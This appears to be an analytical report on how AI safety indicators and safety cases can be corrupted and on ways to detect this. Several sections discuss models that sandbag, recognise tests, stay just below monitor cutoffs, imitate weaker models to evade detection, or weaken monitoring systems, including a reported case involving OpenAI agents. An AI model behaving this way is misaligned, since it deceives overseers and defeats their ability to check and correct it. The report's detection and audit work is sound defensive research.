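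AI researchers can sometimes create an independent figure by closing a loophole and running the test again. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) compares the scores AI agents could get through known shortcuts with the scores their intended abilities supported. In five comparisons, the shortcut added between 0.447 and 1.00 to the score. The largest gap came from a test that gave credit for an empty submission. The researchers had already confirmed a shortcut in each case, so these results do not show how inflated benchmark scores are in general.

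### Improbable answers

An altered record can look normal in the total and strange in its details, like the identical strings of answers in Chicago. *Person-fit* tests look for people whose pattern of right and wrong answers is unlikely given their overall ability. They rely on a model in which each question has a difficulty $b$ and a discrimination $a$, meaning how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Someone of ability $\theta$ answers correctly with probability

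$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

A pupil with $\theta = 0$ has an 88% chance of correctly answering an easy question with $a = 1$ and $b = -2$, and a 12% chance on a hard one with $a = 1$ and $b = 2$. The pupil has a 78% chance of getting only the easy question right and a 1.4% chance of getting only the hard one right. Both results give a score of one out of two.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied the person-fit test to language models. They treated each model as a pupil and each safe response as a correct answer. To imitate a model that behaves better when tested, they told models that someone was evaluating them and that they should be as cautious as possible. The test flagged 90% of runs in which a model was extra cautious only about its weakest category of harm, and 97% of runs in which it was extra cautious only after a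 trigger phrase. But it flagged 35% of runs in which the model was extra cautious throughout, because such a model can look like one that is simply safer.

A second check, which compared the model's results with its own earlier ones, caught 84% of those runs. It requires earlier results from a time when the model was behaving normally. The models were following a prompt, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did not test models trained to evade detection.

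A person-fit test can raise too many or too few false alarms if its cutoff comes from a standard normal table. *Simplicity Above Elegance* (2026) cites a proof that a broad class of person-fit scores does not follow the standard normal distribution when the test-taker's ability is itself an estimate. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instead used the scores of 171 real models to set a cutoff that flagged 10% of them.

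A model told to do badly on a multiple-choice test may favour one answer position. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) told three small models to do badly on questions with ten options. One of them, Llama-3-8B, chose option E 51% of the time, and did so almost as often after Cacioli moved the answers to different letters. It was right 72% of the time when the correct answer was E, and 4% when it was A. The other two models hardly changed their answers. Cacioli does not know how often honest models would produce such a pattern, and warns that a more capable model could avoid it by choosing wrong answers for their content.

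### Digit tests

In many large sets of numbers, far more begin with a 1 than with a 9. *Benford's law* gives the share that begin with the digit $d$:

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1+\frac{1}{d}\right)$$

Under Benford's law, which many sets of figures roughly follow, 30.1% of numbers begin with 1 and 4.6% begin with 9. Steady growth helps to explain why. A sum that grows by 10% a year takes about seven years to get from 100 to 200, but only about one to get from 900 to 1,000, so it begins with a 1 for much longer than with a 9. People who make up numbers tend to use first digits more evenly, which auditors can detect.

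Benford's law applies only to large sets of numbers that fixed limits don't confine to a narrow range. Only about 12% of the ambulance times in the example above would begin with a 1 even if nobody had altered any, so a Benford test would wrongly flag an honest service. The test is also unsuitable for most AI safety indicators, which are percentages or small counts. Customs declarations are often suitable. *Robust inference under Benford's law* (Barabesi, Cerioli and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that a trader should have many transactions and at least one type of goods for every five transactions.

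The last digit is useful in more settings, because each final digit should be about equally common within a short range of times. Tenbensel and colleagues looked at patients whom New Zealand hospitals recorded as staying between 360 and 369 minutes. About 10% should have had a time of exactly 360 minutes, the six-hour limit, but at one hospital the share reached 24% in 2011. A real rush to beat the limit could also raise this share, so staff accounts of stopping the clock early are an important part of the evidence.

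### False alarms and small counts

Suppose a test flags 90% of organisations that game their figures and 10% of those that don't. How far to trust a flag depends on how common gaming is. If $p$ is the share that game, $t$ the share of those that the test catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate, then

$$\text{share of flags that are correct} = \frac{pt}{pt+(1-p)f}$$

The table applies this to 1,000 organisations. The 7% and 33% are the lowest and highest shares in the health-care studies that Bevan and Hood reviewed.

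| Share that game | Gamers flagged | Honest organisations flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 7% | 63 | 93 | 40% |
| 33% | 297 | 67 | 82% |

If gaming is rare, most of those a statistical test flags will be innocent, even if the test looks accurate. The same arithmetic applies to human judgment. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), the auditors' error rates imply that if 1% of assignments involved sabotage, only 1.6% of the assignments they flagged would actually be sabotaged.

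Requiring two tests to agree reduces false alarms. If the tests' errors are independent, two like the one above would jointly flag 81% of gamers and 1% of honest organisations, and if 1% of organisations were gaming their figures, almost half the flags would be correct. Running many tests and acting on any single flag increases false alarms. An honest organisation that faces 20 independent tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

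Gaming is harder to detect when counts are small. Suppose an honest company would report an average of four incidents a year, and an analyst wants a false-alarm rate of no more than 5%. The analyst can then raise an alarm only when the company reports zero incidents. A company that hides half its incidents would report zero only 14% of the time. If the honest average were 40, the analyst could raise an alarm at 29 or fewer, and would catch a company that hid half its incidents about 98% of the time.

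A flag is therefore better as a reason to inspect than as proof.

### The Shipman argument

Harold Shipman, an English general practitioner, killed at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A public inquiry recommended monitoring the number of deaths at each practice, with a method that would have identified Shipman in 1988 if someone had applied it to the records. Bevan and Hood doubt that it would have caught him in practice. Shipman seemed able to stop killing when he had reason to think he was under suspicion. If he had known how many deaths would trigger an alarm, he would probably have stayed below that number, and the alarm would have put many innocent doctors under suspicion of murder. The old records were informative partly because the doctors who kept them did not know anyone would use them this way.

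The argument applies to every test with a known cutoff, but such a test can still limit harm without catching anyone, as long as the person it is meant to catch cannot falsify the count. Shipman, for example, would have had to kill fewer people to stay below the threshold.

People who fabricate data can adapt in a similar way. Barabesi and colleagues designed their tests for traders who know Benford's law and choose first digits to match it. Some traders already under suspicion passed the usual first-digit test but looked highly suspicious on the new tests, which also use later digits. AI models may be able to adapt too. Cacioli cites a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which one team trained models to underperform and another team tried to identify those models. The models imitated the results of weaker models well enough to defeat detection methods based on accuracy.

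Bevan and Hood recommend random checks, which make it harder for organisations to adapt. An auditor could announce that it will check a random sample of records, and publish the sample and the cutoffs only afterwards. Visits can also help. In the children's heart surgery scandal at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, the high death rate distressed staff, and Bevan and Hood think a visitor might have learned of the problem when statistics alone did not reveal it.

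### AI monitoring data and incident logs

Bunching tests suit automated monitoring because it can produce enough records to make even a small peak stand out. Suppose a monitor rates each action of an AI agent from 0 to 100 for suspicion, and a human reviews everything that scores 80 or more. A peak at 78 and 79 could mean that training has taught the agent to stay just below the cutoff, that someone has adjusted the scores, or that the monitor simply tends to give those scores. The developer could check by moving the cutoff to 70 for some of the traffic without telling the teams involved. If a new peak forms just below 70, the agent or a person is responding to the cutoff.

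Incident logs are harder to test because serious incidents are rare, which weakens ratio tests. Comparing sites is more promising if outsiders regrade a random sample of each team's incidents without knowing the original grades. The outsiders would need the raw transcripts, so the developer has to keep them long enough for the regrading.

Most attempts published in 2025 and 2026 examine test results, as Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did, or public information. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared public databases of AI incidents with the risks that companies had described to American investors. In half of the 1,901 incidents, the company involved had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident and did not disclose it in its next filing. Companies had disclosed the type of risk behind 67% of system failures, but only 2% of harms to society at large,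 such as damage to the news media. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

These gaps do not show that companies gamed anything, because the law only requires them to disclose what matters to investors. The databases are incomplete too. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists six stages that an incident has to pass, from someone detecting the harm to a database including the report. If 70% of incidents passed each stage, 12% would reach the database. At 80% per stage, 26% would reach it, so the count would more than double without any increase in harm.

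Matching individual incidents avoids some of this problem. Suppose a public database contains 50 incidents that meet a company's own definition, and the company's log contains 30 of them. The log then covers about 60% of publicly known incidents, even if the database is incomplete. It probably covers a smaller share of the incidents that aren't publicly known, since a company is more likely to log an incident that has already been in the news.

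## Which mechanisms most threaten AI safety indicators

A dynamic safety case for an AI model would rest on tests that the developer runs before release and on records of what the model does in use. Most of the mechanisms seen so far, from Soviet factories to coding agents, could corrupt one or the other. They differ in who has to act, whether anyone has to intend it, and what an auditor could find afterwards:

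| Mechanism | Who acts | Is intent needed? | Resulting harm | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reclassification and other misreporting | Staff who label events | Usually | A false record | The original logs, if anyone kept them |
| Recognising tests (adversarial) | The model | No, a learned habit is enough | Test results that don't describe normal use | Different behaviour in tests and in real work |
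| Training on the monitored signal (causal) | The developer | No | The signal improves but the behaviour doesn't | A gap from a comparable run without that training |
| Old tests on stronger models (extremal) | The developer | No | The indicator stops tracking the risk | Failures that the tests didn't predict |
| Baseline drift | The company, over several releases | No | Risk grows while every comparison passes | A gap from the first version |
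| Threshold effect | Staff or the model | No | Results crowd beside the limit | A peak next to the limit |
| Output distortion | Staff or the model | No | Neglect of whatever nobody measures | None in the indicator itself |
| Selected noise (regressional) | Whoever picks the best score | No | A modest overestimate | A worse result on a fresh test |
| Ratchet effect | Managers | Yes | Safety improvements held back | Almost none |

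Baseline drift means that risk grows because each version of a system only has to match the one before it.

A mechanism is a greater threat to a safety case if it makes the system look safer than it is, can go unnoticed, affects several indicators at once, or works quickly. Speed matters because outside checks are slow. For *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, six people spent about a day a week for three months on one round of review. DeepMind had meant its conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro to hold for the model's "immediate successors" within four months. The safety case came out in May 2025 and the review in April 2026, well after those four months had passed.

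### What one relabelled violation is worth

The method that Herd and Heinemann tested on traffic cones shows how SPI results change confidence in a claim. After $r$ successes and $s$ violations, the expected confidence is

$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

The formula adds one imaginary success and one imaginary violation, so confidence starts at one half when there are no data.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 observations, of which 10 are violations. Confidence is 991/1,002, which implies a failure rate of about 1.1%. If staff relabel eight of the violations as successes, confidence rises to 999/1,002 and the estimated failure rate falls to 0.3%. The method's estimate of remaining uncertainty, $2/(r+s+2)$, is 0.2% in both cases because it depends only on the number of observations, so the false figure looks as well supported as the true one.

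An auditor who rechecks 50 of the 1,000 records at random has only about a one in three chance of picking any of the eight with altered labels. Rechecking every event that an automatic monitor flagged would work much better, provided that staff can't edit the monitor's log.

Herd and Heinemann deliberately make confidence grow slowly while there are no violations and drop immediately when one occurs. Each violation is counted as usual and also brings a penalty, which moves some of the belief in the claim, $r/(r+s+2)$, into disbelief. This is sensible for a system that could hurt people, but it also increases the incentive to relabel violations.

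Suppose one of the next ten observations is a violation. The penalty then moves a share of belief equal to $s/(r+s+2)$, which is 1/12 for those ten observations. Counting alone would lower belief in the claim from 98.8% to 98.7%. With the penalty, belief falls to about 90.5% and takes roughly 7,000 more observations without a violation to recover. Relabelling that one violation therefore raises belief by about 80 times as much as it would without the penalty.

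Weakening the penalty would make the safety case slower to respond to real danger. A better solution is to have the violations labelled by people outside the team whose product the penalty would delay. Herd and Heinemann acknowledge that their method depends heavily on accurate operational data. If a safety case's owners keep updating it with false data, it may be more dangerous than an outdated one, because it looks current. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that merely rubber-stamp a decision, and relabelling violations would give such a case new but misleading numbers every week.

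### Tests built for weaker models

Suppose a developer has an older model carry out 100 acts of sabotage, and a monitor catches 95 of them. The developer then uses the number of alerts as an SPI. A newer model hides its sabotage better, so the monitor catches only 60 acts in every 100. If both models sabotage equally often, alerts fall by more than a third, and the indicator improves because the newer model is more dangerous. This is the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because the newer model is outside the range in which the developer checked the indicator.

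Developers can defend against this by repeating the check with each new model, but the check's reliability depends on how varied its tests are. DeepMind's case used 11 tests of situational awareness. In nine of them, the model had to notice that it couldn't finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. If each distinct test had an even chance of exposing a model that understands its situation, eleven would all miss it about once in 2,000 times, while three would all miss it one time in eight.

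The case also rested on assumptions that could fail at different times. The last column of the table gives events that should reopen the case, based on the reviewers' objections:

| Assumption | Why it may fail | Event that should reopen the case |
|---|---|---|
| The tests cover the awareness a model would need | Prompts, tools and stored notes can supply facts the model lacks | The model gets new tools, or memory that lasts between sessions |
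| A model that fails the tests lacks the ability | It may have held back | Signs that the model recognises tests |
| Staff oversee the model at least as closely as a human employee | It may produce more work than they can review | A team drops an approval step |
| Causing severe harm takes exceptional stealth | Ordinary mistakes have caused huge losses | The model gets access to a system where one change could do such damage |
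| Models in the next four months will be similar | The developer is working to improve the same skills | A jump in test scores |

On the assumption about stealth, the reviewers cite Knight Capital, an American trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 without anyone hiding anything. A faulty software update sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes.

The reviewers could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and DeepMind itself had listed several of the weaknesses. An expiry date alone is not enough, because a new tool can make an assumption false in a day.

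### Training on the monitored signal

When Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning, a single small training run was enough to make the model mention its shortcuts much less often. A developer might have several SPIs that depend on written reasoning, such as the number of suspicious phrases, the monitor's alert rate and the share of tasks sent to a human reviewer. These would all have improved together, and the developer might have mistaken this for agreement between independent sources.

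Even a developer who never trains on a signal may use it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose ten versions are equally safe and each produces an average of 20 alerts in a test. By luck, the lowest count will be about 13, and a fresh test of that version would probably produce about 20. This selected noise is easy to correct. Repeating the choice over many rounds of training is more dangerous, because it favours versions that avoid alerts, whether or not they avoid the behaviour the alerts are meant to catch.

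A developer can guard against both problems by keeping one monitor that nobody uses for training or for choosing versions. Few people should see its results, because the monitor stops being independent once someone uses them to choose a version. The developer should also record each time anyone uses another monitor in training, so that accidental uses can be found.

### Models that recognise a test

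A stealthy enough model can hide its stealth during a test, so a low score could mean that the model has very little of the skill or a great deal of it. The DeepMind reviewers conclude that such tests are useful only for a limited time, and criticise the case for offering no way to detect when they have stopped being useful.

Soviet managers who held back made their factories look less capable than they were. A model can do the same in a test for dangerous abilities, where looking less capable makes it look safer. If a model can tell when it is being tested, this could affect every behavioural test at once, so adding more of them would not help much. Experiments have already shown that some models behave differently depending on what they believe about their graders.

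Developers can rely less on these tests by making claims about what a model can access. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes claims that depend on a model's own properties, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests, from claims that depend on outside controls. If an agent has no connection to a company's payment system, that remains true whether or not the agent recognises a test. An SPI could count changes to the agent's permissions using automatic logs.

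This defence weakens if AI systems also write the software that enforces the permissions. The DeepMind reviewers warn that a misaligned model could then attack the oversight itself, which would no longer be an independent safeguard. Someone other than the model therefore has to check that software.

### Just inside the limit

Herd and Heinemann's method classifies every measurement as either a success or a violation, regardless of how narrow the success was. If suspicion scores of 80 or more count as violations, a thousand actions that score 79 raise confidence to 99.9%, just as a thousand that score zero would.

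Herd and Heinemann also suggest that developers could avoid overreacting by responding only when a drop in confidence persists. Under a crude version of this rule, developers would respond only after violations in three consecutive windows. Violations in every other window would then never trigger a response, whether a team spaced them that way deliberately or the pattern arose by chance.

Threshold effects are easier to deal with than most of the other mechanisms, because an outsider can see scores crowding near the threshold if the developer keeps the raw scores and shares them.

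Setting limits for some risks can also draw attention away from risks without limits. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI companies. Nine companies scored 0% for commitments to look for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored at most 10%. Most policies concentrated on categories the companies had already defined, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Targets may have had little to do with the low scores, because unknown risks are hard to look for. But a company that rewarded its teams only for meeting SPIs on known risks would give them a reason to neglect other risks, and that neglect would be output distortion.

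### No worse than the last version

Developers struggle to calculate the absolute risk of an advanced AI model, so they often compare the model with something else. One template claim from Lee and colleagues is that a system is "at least as safe as the previous deployed version" on relevant tests.

Suppose the first version of a model fails 1% of its safety tests, and the company accepts any update whose failure rate is at most 10% higher than the previous version's. The first update could fail 1.1% of the tests and the second 1.21%. After 12 updates the rate could be 3.1%, about three times the original, although every update passed its comparison. A fixed limit of 1.5% would have stopped the fifth update.

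A rule against any statistically significant worsening also allows gradual drift, because small changes are hard to detect. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a developer would need about 130,000 tests of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 1.1%.

Comparisons with an older system also depend on whether that system was safe. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and found that comparative claims often didn't specify whether the older system had been shown to be safe. At most 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring during use.

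Their own case study shows that a favourable comparison can prove little. In a pilot, an AI model replaced one of the two people who assess bids for government contracts. Inconsistency between reviewers averaged 3.0% for two humans and 2.8% for a human and the model, a difference of less than half a bid on 200 made-up bids. The limit for the human and the model was 5%, so that pair could have been considerably less consistent than two humans and still met it.

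*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that shifting baselines may produce a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which total risk grows undetected. AI companies compare their models with human performance, their own previous models or competitors' models. Comparing with competitors can spread the drift between companies, because if one company lowers its standards, the others have an easier comparison to pass. Stelling and colleagues report that version 3.0 of DeepMind's safety framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds relative to competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

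The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Stelling and colleagues cite, notes that a company with fixed limits could be at a disadvantage if its competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. But a company can take its competitors into account and still measure its own drift. It can keep the first version of its model, run new tests on both that version and the latest one, and publish the difference.

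An absolute limit prevents this kind of drift, if someone can measure the risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite an American aviation standard under which the chance of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. An aircraft has to meet that limit however safe its predecessor was. AI companies mostly set limits on a model's abilities instead, and Ziosi and colleagues point out that ability is only a proxy for risk.

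### What the law counts as an incident

Legal reporting duties create another threshold that a company may want to stay below. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to report incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and will require them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The developer will often be the first to know about an event and must decide whether it is serious enough to report.

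Definitions based on harm can set a very high threshold. According to the DeepMind reviewers, harm counts as catastrophic under the RAISE Act if a single incident kills or severely injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion in property damage. Their own review used more than 100 deaths as one test of severe harm, and the safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues used 1,000. An accident that killed 80 people and did little other damage would be catastrophic under the RAISE Act's definition but would not meet the other two thresholds.

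Developers could learn from many events that harm nobody. When two OpenAI agents weakened the company's monitoring systems, OpenAI could have called this a loss of control, a software fault or overzealous instruction-following. Only the first sounds like a safety incident. Ziosi and colleagues warn that companies may game thresholds and definitions to reduce their regulatory burden, and an event that fits several descriptions lets them do so without lying.

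A company will probably have very few incidents that meet a high legal threshold, so the legal count is a poor SPI for the same reasons as a small railway team's injury count. A developer could instead log what happened in plain terms, such as "agent disabled a monitor for 40 minutes", and apply each legal definition afterwards. If the law or a lawyer's opinion then changed, the legal count would change but the event would stay in the log.

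SB 53 also allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own published safety framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is unclear. This gives companies a reason to promise less. An earlier version of DeepMind's framework stated that the safety case "will be updated" through further testing and revised threat models, while version 3.0 states that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". There is no evidence that the law prompted this change, and DeepMind's internal practice may not have changed. But an outsider would now find it harder to show that the company had failed to update a safety case when it should have.

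### Misreporting or adaptive models

Judged by the four criteria, the six most serious mechanisms rank roughly as follows:

| Rank and mechanism | Does the case look safer than it is? | Can it act unnoticed? | Which indicators does it hit? | How fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reclassification and other misreporting | Yes | Yes, if the company controls the logs | All that use the incident log | One decision |
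| 2. Models that recognise tests | Yes | Yes, until someone compares tests with real work | All behavioural tests | One new model |
| 3. Training on the monitored signal | Yes | Yes, unless there is an independent signal | All that depend on the signal | One training run |
| 4. Old tests on stronger models | Yes | Yes, until failures appear | All that the developer checked only on older models | One new model |
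| 5. Baseline drift | Yes | Yes, if nobody tests the first version again | All comparative claims | Several releases |
| 6. Threshold effect | Partly | Not if outsiders see the raw scores | Usually one per limit | Weeks, or one training run |

Output distortion could rank higher where a safety case leaves out an important risk, but its effect varies too much for a fixed rank. Selected noise is easy to correct with a fresh test. The ratchet ranks last because it holds back improvements but doesn't make a system look safer than it is. The order of the top two mechanisms is the most open to dispute.

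Misreporting has much more evidence behind it. People did it in Chicago's schools, English ambulance services and the control room at Dallas, without advanced technology and often without a bonus at stake. AI companies have few published safeguards against it. In the 12 policies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, no company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference, and seven scored 0% for internal audit. Companies may do more than they publicly promise.

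The DeepMind reviewers also took ordinary organisational failure seriously. They considered it "highly plausible" that, without strong oversight, staff would gradually give AI systems more freedom and understand less of what the systems were doing. This could happen even if the model had no bad aims. They rated the chance that a misaligned model would deliberately weaken safety systems as low to moderate, though rising.

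Most of the proven misreporting comes from industries outside AI, and even there it may be uncommon. The audit of air traffic facilities other than Dallas, for example, found very few wrong labels.

Adaptive models arguably rank first because they could do more damage and would be harder to catch. A hospital's staff can falsify only that hospital's figures, but thousands of copies of a model may share the same tendency. Whistle-blowers helped to expose the problems at Dallas and in the English ambulance services, but a developer can't count on one copy of a model to report another. Models may also influence the people who check them. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection. Models are also getting more capable every few months, whereas people are probably no better at falsifying records than they were 20 years ago.

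But most of the evidence for this view comes from experiments that researchers designed to provoke bad behaviour, and there are few known incidents from real use.

For SPIs based on operating data, misreporting is the larger danger at present. It is also the one to fix first, because developers need accurate operating records to find out whether a model behaves differently in tests. If staff have relabelled violations that occurred in use, a model that behaves well only in tests will appear to behave well in use too.

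The order reverses for a safety case like DeepMind's, which rests mainly on a model failing certain tests. It may also reverse for operating data once AI systems label incidents and maintain the monitors, because the same model could then misbehave and misreport what it did. Before handing over that work, a developer could set up a log that no model or product team can edit, and have outsiders regrade a random sample of its entries.
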